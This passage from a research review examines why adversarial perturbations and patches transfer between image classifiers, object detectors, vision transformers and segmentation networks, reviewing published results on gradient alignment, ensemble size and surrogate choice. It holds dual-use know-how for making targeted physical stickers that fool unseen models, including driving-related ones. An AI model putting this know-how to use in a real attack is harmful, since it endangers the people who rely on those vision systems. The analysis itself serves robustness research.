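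*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends this account to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the training data influence which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data should develop similar overlaps and fall for similar attacks. However, interference alone does not easily explain the results from the mislabelled training set. If the perturbations contained nothing characteristic of cats, it is hard to see how a new network could learn to recognise cats from them.

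### When two networks' gradients point the same way

Whatever the networks share, it should show up in their gradients. Take the gradient of the target's score with respect to the pixels in network A, g_A, and the same gradient in network B, g_B. The usual measure of their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If an attacker changes the picture by a small step of length s along A's gradient, the target's score in B changes by approximately

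s · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

A picture with only two pixels shows how this works. Suppose that A's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A step of length 1 along it adds 0.6 to the first pixel and 0.8 to the second. These are the effects on A and three other networks:

| Network | Gradient of the "toaster" score | Cosine with A | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1 | +5 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.96 | +4.8 |
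| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−3, −4) | −1 | −5 |

The attack on A works almost as well on B, has no effect on C and has the opposite effect on D. An attacker who also has C's gradient can still fool both A and C, because a step of length 1 along the average of their gradients raises both scores by about 3.5. No small step raises the scores of both A and D.

The formula also explains why transfer often works better in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same whichever network is attacked, but the two networks' gradients can differ in length. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, to recognise handwritten digits and gave the two networks in each pair gradients of different lengths. With lengths of 0.1 and 7, examples made on the network with the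 short gradient fooled the other 77 percent of the time, while examples made on the network with the long gradient succeeded 14 percent of the time.

Two random directions in the space of a real picture's colour values are almost always nearly at right angles. Their typical cosine is about 1/√n for n colour values, which is 0.036 for a 28 by 28 greyscale digit and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Adam and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.209 between LeNets trained without any constraint on the angle. That is about six times the typical random value for digits, but still far from perfect alignment, which would be a cosine of 1.

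They then trained pairs of LeNets to have gradients at a particular angle and compared how often untargeted examples made on one fooled the other:

| Gradients of the two networks | Transfer in each direction |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 27% and 31% |
| Parallel | 72% and 74% |
| At right angles | 12% and 13% |
| Opposite | 44% and 49% |

The architecture, training pictures and labels were the same in every pair, and Adam and colleagues kept the two gradients similar in length, so the differences are good evidence that alignment affects transfer, at least in small networks. The last row is surprising because opposite gradients should have blocked transfer completely. Adam and colleagues point out that the average cosine only fell to about −0.9, not −1, and suggest that a large step could carry the picture over a peak in the other network's confidence and down the far side.

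Their perturbations were unusually large, and the formula is reliable only for small steps. A sticker replaces pixels outright, so the gradients on a clean picture are probably a poor guide to whether it will transfer. Gradient alignment during the sticker's training, averaged over many pictures, should matter more. But alignment describes how an attack transfers without explaining why two separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

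### Why slightly robust networks make better sources

If each network relies on a mixture of shared and private features, an attacker would like a source network (one used to compute the attack) that has few private ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a small dose of adversarial training produces such a network. They used ResNet50s trained to resist perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length ε. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed a faint perturbation aimed at a randomly assigned target class, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. The table shows how often other networks gave the target class:

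| Attacked network | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source (ε = 0.1) | More robust source (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |

An ε of 0.1 nearly doubled the success rate on VGG16, even though it is tiny compared with the attacks themselves, which could have a length of up to about 24 in a 224-pixel picture. The first column also counts against the idea that similar architecture explains transfer. ResNet50V2 is a revised ResNet50, but attacks from an ordinary ResNet50 worked less often on it than on any other network in the table.

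To find out why slight robustness helps, Springer and colleagues compared the networks' features. They perturbed one picture until the source network's second-to-last layer, which feeds the class scores, gave nearly the same output as for a second, unrelated picture. They then measured how similar another network's outputs for the two pictures were at the same layer. In VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with ε = 0.1 and 0.33 with ε = 5. The pattern was similar in Inception v3, where the corresponding values were 0.58, 0.67 and 0.54.

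They infer that ordinary networks share few features, or only a few very vulnerable ones, while a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with every other network's. Stronger adversarial training probably makes the source network stop using features that ordinary networks still rely on. This qualifies the view of Ilyas and colleagues that any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features. A few shared features may suffice to cause an error in another network, but causing a specific wrong answer seems to require more overlap.

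*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) gives another explanation, based mostly on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes a network smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less from one point to the next, so attacks on it depend less on local irregularities. But it also makes the network's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. A little adversarial training makes the network much smoother and reduces the similarity only slightly. With more, smoothness stops improving while similarity keeps falling. This is compatible with the feature account, since a network that ignores fragile private features would probably also be smoother.

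The ensemble used to train the ImageNet-Patch stickers included no robust network, which may be one reason those stickers transferred poorly. But Springer's results don't apply directly to stickers. Training a sticker over many pictures, positions and angles already keeps it from relying on very fragile features, so a slightly robust source network might help it less than it helps a faint perturbation.

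### The same answers from different internal codes

Two networks can give the same output for every picture and still represent it differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to compare attacks on the input with attacks on the representation (the numbers in one of the inner layers).

Suppose network A computes two internal numbers and scores "toaster" as 3 times the first minus the second. Network B stores the same numbers in the opposite order and swaps its weights to match. Both networks give the same score for every picture, so any sticker that fools one fools the other. But adding 1 to the number stored first raises the score by 3 in network A and lowers it by 1 in network B.

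Suppose one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the picture x and w is its final weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function, and a change to the picture has the same effect on both. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means both networks have the same final weights.

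If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second network suffers a fraction R of the effect. R averages 0 and has a variance of 1/H, and

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With ResNet50's 2,048 channels, R would typically be about ±0.02, and the chance of getting at least a tenth of the original effect would be below one in 10,000.

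Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed. They computed universal perturbations meant to make the networks classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class, and applied them either to the pictures or to one of several inner layers. Attacks on the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. Attacks on the inner layers succeeded on the networks used to make them but rarely on the others. Attacks on the first layer were a partial exception, possibly because the networks' representations had not diverged much yet. In language models, attacks on inner layers transferred between fine-tuned copies of the same model, whose representations were very similar.

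So networks with the same architecture, data and labels can share weaknesses even if they represent images differently inside. A sticker acts on the input, and each network can turn it into long feature vectors in its own channels, which don't need to match those of the other networks. The mathematical argument can't explain transfer between real networks on its own, because it assumes that the networks compute exactly the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The experiment also doesn't show what role architecture plays, since all ten classifiers had the same one.

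### Sensitive regions in robust classifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B (a more recent convolutional network) and two vision transformers. For each network, they mapped which colour values in a picture had a clearly positive gradient, a clearly negative one or almost none. The maps of two ordinary networks, or of an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, had a cosine similarity close to zero. The maps of adversarially trained networks resembled one another across architectures and were concentrated on the objects in the picture.

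Transfer followed the same pattern. These are untargeted rates for faint perturbations of at most 4 steps per colour value, on pictures that all the networks had labelled correctly:

| Source | Attacked network | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | Robust ResNet-50 | 6.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% |

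Transfer rates between robust networks look low partly because these networks are hard to fool even with full access. Direct attacks fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2 percent of pictures and the robust ConvNeXt-B on 14.2 percent. Attacks transferred between different robust architectures succeeded 10 to 32 percent as often as direct attacks. Those transferred from the ordinary to the robust ResNet-50 succeeded about 1 percent as often, although the two networks have the same design.

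Wang and colleagues warn that breaking one robust defence may expose the whole family. For classifiers, an average transfer rate of 5.8 percent is weak evidence for that. The comparison of the two ResNet-50s is more relevant here because it fits the ImageNet-Patch results, in which stickers trained on ordinary networks almost never made adversarially trained ones predict the target class. A sticker trained on a robust network might do better against other robust networks. However, the shared regions may not help it much, because they depend on the objects in each picture, and a universal sticker has to work wherever it is placed.

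### The effect of shared pictures and labels

In sticker tests, the training ensemble and the unseen network have usually learned from the same pictures with the same labels, which gives the attacker an advantage that a real attacker may not have. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found this overlap in nearly all the earlier work they reviewed in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), and tried to measure its effect. They used universal perturbations of the whole image, not stickers, and counted any loss of accuracy as a success.

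They collected about 2 million new pictures from Flickr and Google, selected up to 25 classes and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. They trained substitute networks on about 1,000 pictures per class and used these to train a generator of perturbations. The attacked networks were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes that had also learned from ImageNet's pictures and its 1,000 labels. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in the attacked networks:

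| Substitute networks | New pictures, 14 classes | New pictures, about 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNetV3, DenseNet-121, VGG11, VGG16 | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNetV3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Sharing ImageNet made the attack stronger in every row, by 4 to 14 percentage points over the 25-class substitutes. With only two classes, the first group of substitutes caused a loss of 33.6 percent, which widened the advantage of shared data and labels to 24 points. Replacing the two VGGs with two ResNets changed the result by 1 to 6 points. In these tests, what the substitutes had learned generally mattered more than which of the two families they came from.

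Jalwana and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate the threat, and the direction of the effect supports them. The cause is less certain because the new substitutes differed in more than their pictures. They also had far fewer classes and, with 25 classes, about 25,000 training pictures instead of 1.3 million. An ImageNet substitute restricted to the same 25 classes and the same number of pictures would have shown how much of the gap came from sharing pictures. When the researchers attacked the small networks with perturbations made on ImageNet networks, the results were irregular. For the first group, the loss was 43.9 percent with 14 classes and 27.3 percent with about 25.

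The substitutes trained on new pictures also kept most of their effect (81 to 93 percent in the 25-class tests). Some of that effect may be plain damage to the picture, which would lower accuracy on any network. Forcing a chosen class is a stricter test of what networks share, and it depends more directly on the labels. An attacker whose training networks have no "toaster" class can't optimise a sticker for that answer in the usual way. The success rates of targeted stickers measured on ImageNet networks are therefore likely too optimistic for a network with unknown training data, but these experiments don't show by how much.

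### How far do stacked convolutions explain it?

Architecture affects how well attacks transfer. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the architectures of 69 ImageNet classifiers are by testing how well attacks on one worked on another. All 69 perform the same task, so the labels can't explain why some pairs share more weaknesses than others. Differences in training still could, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

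Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) varied the architecture in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*. Their program started with a few convolutional networks and repeatedly added, changed or removed convolutions, pooling layers and skip connections. It trained each new network on CIFAR-10, penalizing gradients that aligned with those of a fixed ResNet-34. The program kept networks that did well on both clean pictures and pictures perturbed to fool the ResNet-34. The evolved networks resisted these attacks much better than a standard architecture trained with the same penalty. They also resisted attacks designed to fool VGG, DenseNet and SqueezeNet.

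This shows that the design matters, but it is also evidence that stacked convolutions alone don't make attacks transfer, because the evolved networks are stacks of convolutions too. The ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 also stack convolutions, and attacks hardly transferred between them. Because Operiano and colleagues selected their networks for resistance, the result doesn't measure how much of the ordinary transfer between VGG, ResNet and Inception comes from the similar design of those three networks.

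Convolutions respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, which probably helps make each network vulnerable to some universal sticker. They don't determine which pattern a network classifies as a toaster, since that depends on weights learned from pictures and labels. Shared training is therefore the more plausible reason why one pattern works on several networks, although the evidence comes from perturbations of whole images rather than stickers.

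Similar design and similar training could both contribute to the sticker results. Similar design can't easily explain why the ImageNet-Patch stickers worked better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, but the stickers' weak effect on a vision transformer suggests that convolutions may still matter. To separate the two causes, someone would have to test one sticker on networks of the same design trained on different pictures, and on networks of different designs trained the same way.

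## Does training against more networks make a sticker transfer better?

Training against more networks probably does make a sticker transfer better, but each extra network helps less than the one before, and nearly all the measurements come from faint perturbations of the whole picture rather than from stickers. More networks should help for the same reason that more photographs help when training a classifier. A classifier trained on only ten photographs of beagles may learn to recognise the sofa behind them. Similarly, a sticker trained against only a few networks may exploit quirks that unseen networks don't share. The ImageNet-Patch stickers seem to have overfitted in this way, since their success rate fell from 43 percent on their three training networks to 7 percent on ordinary unseen ones.

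### Ensembles of up to 64 networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 pretrained networks, including VGGs, ResNets, Inception v3 and several transformers. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. For 100 pictures, they computed faint perturbations that changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255 and aimed at one of five classes: cat, car, ship, deer or bird. They then tested the pictures on seven unseen networks, among them Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The targeted success rate (ASR, for attack success rate) roughly followed the rule

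ASR = α log T + C

where T is the number of networks in the ensemble. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so C is the rate with a single network, and α sets how fast the rate rises. Since log 2T = log T + log 2, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same amount, α log 2. Suppose the rate is 10 percent with one network and each doubling adds 10 points:

| Networks | Success rate | Gain per added network |
|---|---|---|
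| 1 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 30% | 5 points |
| 8 | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 50% | 1.3 points |
| 32 | 60% | 0.6 points |
| 64 | 70% | 0.3 points |

The same rule would give 100 percent for 512 networks and 110 percent for 1,024, so it must fail at some point. Liu and colleagues ran into the 100 percent limit in their untargeted test and had to reduce the perturbation to 2 steps per colour value, because the rate quickly reached 100 percent with a larger one. The limit for a sticker may be much lower. Training against more networks helps the optimiser find the pattern that works best on networks in general, but even the best pattern of a given size may fail on many of them.

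Within the tested range, the rule fits reasonably well, with a typical miss of 5 to 6 percentage points based on the fitting errors that Liu and colleagues report. Small ensembles gave erratic results that depended on which networks they included. In a comparison of methods under the same general settings, the best one made unseen networks label 58 to 79 percent of pictures "car" or "ship", depending on the network. Larger ensembles of ordinary networks also raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points on two networks that had been trained to resist attacks, though these two used early forms of adversarial training from 2016 and 2017.

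### What the theory assumes

The paper also contains a theorem comparing the best perturbation for the T networks in the ensemble with the best one for all networks of interest. It assumes that the T networks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As T becomes very large, the distance between the two perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the extra loss in proportion to 1/T, so four times as many networks would halve the distance and cut the extra loss to a quarter.

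Liu and colleagues say that their networks don't meet the assumption, because all of them are public and pretrained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, not as an explanation of the measured rates. For the cross-entropy loss, the theorem gives an average extra loss of D/(2T), where D is the number of values the attacker can change and T is the number of networks. A 224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, so the extra loss with 64 networks would be 1,176. The measured losses are between 0 and 10, so the formula evidently applies only to far larger ensembles.

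A sticker might need fewer training networks than a faint perturbation does, because it has fewer adjustable values (D in the formula) and so fewer ways to overfit. A 50-pixel sticker has only 7,500 colour values, so for the same number of networks (T) its predicted extra loss is a twentieth of that for the whole picture. This is only a hint, since the formula still gives an implausible extra loss of 59 for a sticker trained on 64 networks.

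### When the networks' gradients cancel

A large ensemble can also make the optimisation harder. If T gradients all have length 1 and the cosine between any two of them is c, their average has length

√((1 + (T − 1)c) / T)

This number also measures progress. If the attacker takes a small step along the average, each network's target score rises by this fraction of what a step of the same length along its own gradient would achieve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine of only 0.0055 between the gradients of four networks. The table compares that value with an invented one of 0.2:

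| Networks | Progress per network, c = 0.0055 | Progress per network, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

This can happen even when the gradients don't oppose each other. If they are nearly at right angles, averaging them removes most of what is specific to each network, and little is left when the networks have little in common.

Liu and colleagues observed what they call gradient conflict with MI-FGSM, a standard attack that adds momentum by combining each new gradient with earlier ones. As they increased the number of networks from 1 to 30, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero and the optimisation stalled. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks point in more or less random directions.

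Some optimisers are designed to avoid the problem. SVRE reduces variance by attacking one network at a time and correcting its gradient for how much it differed from the ensemble average at the start of the round. CWA, developed by Chen and colleagues, searches for images where the networks' gradients agree and the loss changes little nearby. Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic rule only with optimisers of this kind, although MI-FGSM also improved as the ensemble grew.

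The 2017 sticker code trains against the networks in turn, which avoids averaging across them, but a training step against one network may still undo part of the previous step against another.

### Strong networks and different networks

The choice of networks should matter as well as their number. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define the transferability error of an attacked image as the average loss that the best possible attack would cause across all networks, minus the average loss that this one causes. In the untargeted case they study, a higher loss is better for the attacker. If f is a network's output, y the correct label and the loss is (f − y)², then

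transferability error = best possible loss − (mean of f − y)² − variance of f

Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability, because it measures how far the attack pushes the average network from the right answer. They call the variance diversity, because it measures how much the networks disagree about the attacked image. A higher value of either reduces the error, so they advise attackers to choose networks that are both strong and different, but add that both terms can't be maximised at once.

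The formula is correct, but a small example shows why diversity in this sense isn't always what an attacker wants. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative output is a mistake:

| Outputs of three networks | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| −3, −1, +1 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 2 |

The attack in the second row has the higher average loss, yet it fools fewer networks. The same paper gives a better argument for diversity, an upper bound on the transferability error. The bound gets tighter with more networks, simpler networks, and networks whose weights depend less on one another, so four nearly identical VGGs count for less than four independent networks.

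Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on simple picture sets such as handwritten digits and used up to 18 of them to attack a ResNet-18. Vulnerability mattered far more than variance, which was about a tenth of the loss in one test and about a hundredth in another. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of networks rose. But they added networks without convolutions first and convolutional ones afterwards, so the ensemble became more like the ResNet-18 as it grew, which may explain some of the improvement.

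Yang and colleagues held the number of networks at four and varied the families, using faint, untargeted perturbations on ImageNet pictures. Their published averages include VGG19 and DenseNet-121, which were in the training ensemble in some rows, so this table leaves both out. The remaining six targets are two transformers and four defended networks:

| Training ensemble | Average success on six unseen targets |
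|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 55% |
| Four ResNets | 66% |
| Four DPNs (dual-path networks) | 67% |
| Four DenseNets | 70% |
| One from each family | 72% |

The mixed ensemble did best, but it beat the DenseNet ensemble by only 2 points, while the DenseNet ensemble beat the VGG ensemble by 15. An attacker who doesn't know which family works best gains more from mixing, because the four single-family ensembles average 65 percent.

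*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that success on CIFAR-10 also depended on the mix of networks. Using four networks instead of two raised the average success rate by around 20 percent, and including more convolutional networks made the attack work better on convolutional targets. An attacker who expects one kind of network should therefore include more of that kind.

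### Using many networks at a lower cost

Every network in the ensemble adds computing time and memory to each step. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this by choosing a few networks at random for each step from a larger pool, so the perturbation eventually meets most of the pool. With a pool of 20 and the MI attack, they measured these untargeted rates across eight unseen networks:

| Networks per step | Average success |
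|---|---|
| The same 4 every time | 72.6% |
| A random 4 out of 20 | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 93.2% |

The random selection achieved about three quarters of the gain from using all 20 networks, with a fifth of the computation. Averaged over eight attack methods, it was 8.5 points better than a fixed set of four networks. Its advantage was smallest with the strongest methods, where the fixed set already succeeded on more than 92 percent of pictures. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool from 4 to 40 networks, the improvement slowed after about 20. These results also show that plain averaging can benefit from 20 networks despite gradient conflict, at least when any wrong answer counts as a success.

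The method should suit stickers because training a sticker takes thousands of steps, whereas each perturbation took only ten. Even in a pool of 64, each network would be used many times.

An attacker who can query the target network can also use its responses to adjust how much each training network counts. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) compute a targeted perturbation from a weighted sum of the training networks' losses. If it fails, they raise and lower one weight, compute a new perturbation for each setting, and keep whichever does better on the target. The search covers only 20 weights instead of thousands of pixels. On VGG-19, equal weights succeeded for 54 percent of pictures at the first query, and the search raised this to 96 percent within 50 queries, with an average of about three queries per picture.

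The 54 percent is the relevant figure for a sticker that has to work unchanged, and it is favourable to the attacker because the 20 networks included VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16. Computing one query took 2.4 seconds with 4 networks and 18 seconds with 20. For a universal sticker, each new set of weights would require another training run, which took about an hour in the 2017 white-box experiment, but the attacker would need to search only once, not for every picture.

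### A comparison under equal conditions

Papers on new attacks often compare them with weak alternatives or use different settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, retested a large number of attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, with faint perturbations of at most 16 steps per colour value. For the ensemble attacks, they trained on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. Their averages cover 13 targets, including those four, so the last column here gives the average for the other nine (four transformers and five defences):

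| Ensemble method, untargeted | All 13 targets | Nine unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| AdaEA (adjusts the networks' weights) | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SMER (learns the networks' weights) | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| MBA (samples variants of the networks) | 74.1% | 63.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust weights or regularise gradients outperform plain averaging. Their figures don't support this, since only AdaEA beats plain averaging, by less than half a point, and the other three do worse. MBA clearly performs best, and it changes the sample of networks rather than how they are averaged. It briefly fine-tunes a network and draws many slightly different versions of it, which gives the attack more networks to generalise from.

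CWA did much better in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), where it fooled an unseen AlexNet on 92.4 percent of pictures, compared with 78.4 percent for the plain momentum attack. Two of the five training networks in that paper had been adversarially trained, as had two of the six in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The 2026 ensemble had none, which may be why CWA failed to help. But Liu and colleagues used CWA successfully with ordinary networks. They used more networks and 40 steps instead of 10, so those settings probably matter too.

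Making the networks predict a chosen class was far harder. Plain averaging succeeded for about 99 percent of pictures on three of the four convolutional networks in the ensemble and 40 percent on the fourth, VGG-16, but for only 0.3 percent on average on the other nine models. Training against four networks evidently does not guarantee that a targeted attack will transfer.

Some attacks on a single network did much better by transforming the picture at every step. These were all trained on ResNet-50 alone:

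| Transformation | VGG-16, any error | VGG-16, chosen class | Inception v3, any error | Inception v3, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination (L2T) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 90.8% | 15.1% |
| Elastic warping (DeCoWA) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 94.2% | 15.3% |
| Transformations plus random perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 19.7% | 98.7% | 27.3% |

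Without such transformations, the MI attack caused errors on 57.9 percent of pictures on VGG-16 and 37.4 percent on Inception v3. The four methods cause errors almost equally often, but L2T forces a chosen class about three times as often as the next best. Ranking methods by how often they cause any error is therefore a poor guide for making a toaster sticker, which has to force one class. Sticker training already varies the sticker's size, angle and position, so further transformations may help it less than they help a faint perturbation.

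### Missing tests on stickers

No published test appears to have compared stickers trained on ensembles of different sizes on the same unseen ImageNet classifiers. Brown and colleagues trained stickers on ensembles of two sizes but tested only the smaller ensemble's sticker on an unseen network. Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing whether an ensemble's composition matters. Their ResNet-only sticker transferred somewhat better than their VGG-only one, but they didn't report results for a mixed ensemble.

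Research on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, offers some indirect evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, design camouflage textures for vehicles. They argue that gradient conflicts are worse for physical patterns because these have so few adjustable values, which is in tension with the idea that fewer values mean less overfitting. When they gave an existing ensemble method a set of very different detectors, its camouflage transferred less well than camouflage that another method had optimised on a single detector. Because the methods differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble. They recommend choosing detectors whose gradients are neither too similar nor too different, and their own method realigns the conflicting parts of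 the gradients before combining them.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains one sticker on several detectors and adjusts their weights during training to keep detectors with large losses from dominating. At each step, the method subtracts an amount proportional to each detector's loss from its weight, then rescales the weights. With three equal weights, losses of 0.105, 0.693 and 4.605 and a step size of 0.05, the new weights would be 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. But if a detector's loss stays high, its weight may fall so low that the sticker gets little training against the kind of network where it most needs to improve.

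## Do stickers also transfer to vision transformers and vision-language models?

A vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns the colour values in each square into a vector called a token. Its layers then mix information between tokens by attention instead of applying small filters. Each layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, uses softmax to turn each token's 196 scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of all the tokens' information to that token.

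A sticker 50 pixels wide touches between 16 and 25 tokens, depending on how it lies on the grid. In a convolutional network, its influence would spread gradually from layer to layer, but attention can carry it to the opposite corner of the picture in one layer. The attention scores determine how much of it arrives. If a token under the sticker has the same score as the other 195 tokens, its weight is 0.5 percent. If its score is 5 points higher, its weight is 43 percent, and at 8 points higher it is 94 percent. A sticker whose tokens score highly can therefore dominate a transformer, much as a few long feature vectors dominate a convolutional network.

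Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested adversarial stickers on ImageNet pictures with DeiT-small, a vision transformer, and a ResNet50 trained with the same settings. They optimised each sticker for one picture, with white-box access, and counted any wrong label as a success. DeiT-small divides a picture into 196 squares, and a sticker the size of one square fooled it on 61.5 percent of pictures and ResNet50 on 30.6 percent. But when they applied ordinary image damage to 96 of the squares, DeiT-small made errors on 7.4 percent of pictures and ResNet50 on 18.2 percent.

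Attention seems to explain both results. In the attention maps, the transformer gave little weight to squares with ordinary damage but shifted some of its attention to the optimised squares. Gu and colleagues also smoothed the attention weights so that one token could hardly dominate, which made the transformers harder to fool.

These white-box results don't show whether a sticker optimised on convolutional networks would attract a transformer's attention. Such a sticker may act like ordinary image damage, which transformers tolerate well. That would fit Kumar and Agarwal's test, in which the ready-made ImageNet-Patch stickers barely lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy.

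### The same method or the same sticker?

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, appear to have found much stronger transfer. They write that stickers "originally designed for CNNs" can effectively transfer to vision transformers. The models had to decide whether a picture shows a person. One transformer missed the person in 66.4 percent of the stickered pictures, and a version they describe as pre-trained on more data missed the person in 40.0 percent.

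However, the researchers evidently optimised a new sticker for each transformer they attacked. The paper lists a different number of training steps for each target model, from 3,024 to 5,328, and the loss is the target model's probability for "person". The method came from work on convolutional networks, where it was used to hide people from object detectors. The introduction mentions moving stickers from YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, to transformers, but the results include no separate figures for that. The only clear example of transfer is a picture in which a sticker made for one transformer reduced another's confidence in "person" from 99 to 30 percent.

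The rates are also hard to interpret as white-box results. The stickers were resized to 30–60 percent of the picture, and the pictures were close crops of people, so a plain card might have hidden enough of the picture to cause many of the errors. Cools and colleagues did not compare the stickers with random noise, leaving that to future work. The apparent benefit of more pre-training data is based on one sticker per model, and the two stickers had different amounts of training.

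Kazoom and colleagues report that 64-pixel stickers had targeted success rates above 99 percent on several transformers. These aren't transfer rates either, because they trained their generator using the output of the network they attacked.

However, the positions they chose with ResNet-50's heat map often worked on transformers too. A 32-pixel sticker made ViT-B/16 output the target class for 89 percent of pictures at those positions and for 0.5 percent at random ones. On ViT-B/32, which uses larger squares, the rate at the heat-map positions was only 29 percent. Placing the sticker in the centre worked better on both networks (96 and 79 percent), but the heat-map positions worked better on ViT-L/16 and Swin-B/16, by 28 and 39 percentage points. A convolutional network's heat map can therefore help an attacker choose where to place a sticker to fool some transformers, perhaps because both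 kinds of network rely on the same part of the object.

### Segmentation networks

Researchers have tested transfer in both directions on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of a picture. The usual score is mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area divided by the number in at least one of them, and the network's score is the average over all classes. If a network marks 120 pixels as road, the true road has 100, and 90 pixels are in both, the score for "road" is 90/130, or 69 percent.

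Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, trained one sticker on each of six convolutional networks and one on SegFormer, a transformer. They pasted each sticker into the centre of street scenes, where it covered 1.9 percent of the picture, and tried to cause errors of any kind. The table gives the scores of four of the networks, in percent:

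| Sticker | PIDNet-L | PIDNet-M | BiSeNetV2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 90.0 | 86.2 | 68.4 | 81.2 |
| Trained on PIDNet-L | 79.1 | 86.1 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Trained on BiSeNetV2 | 89.9 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 81.1 |
| Trained on SegFormer | 90.0 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 44.9 |

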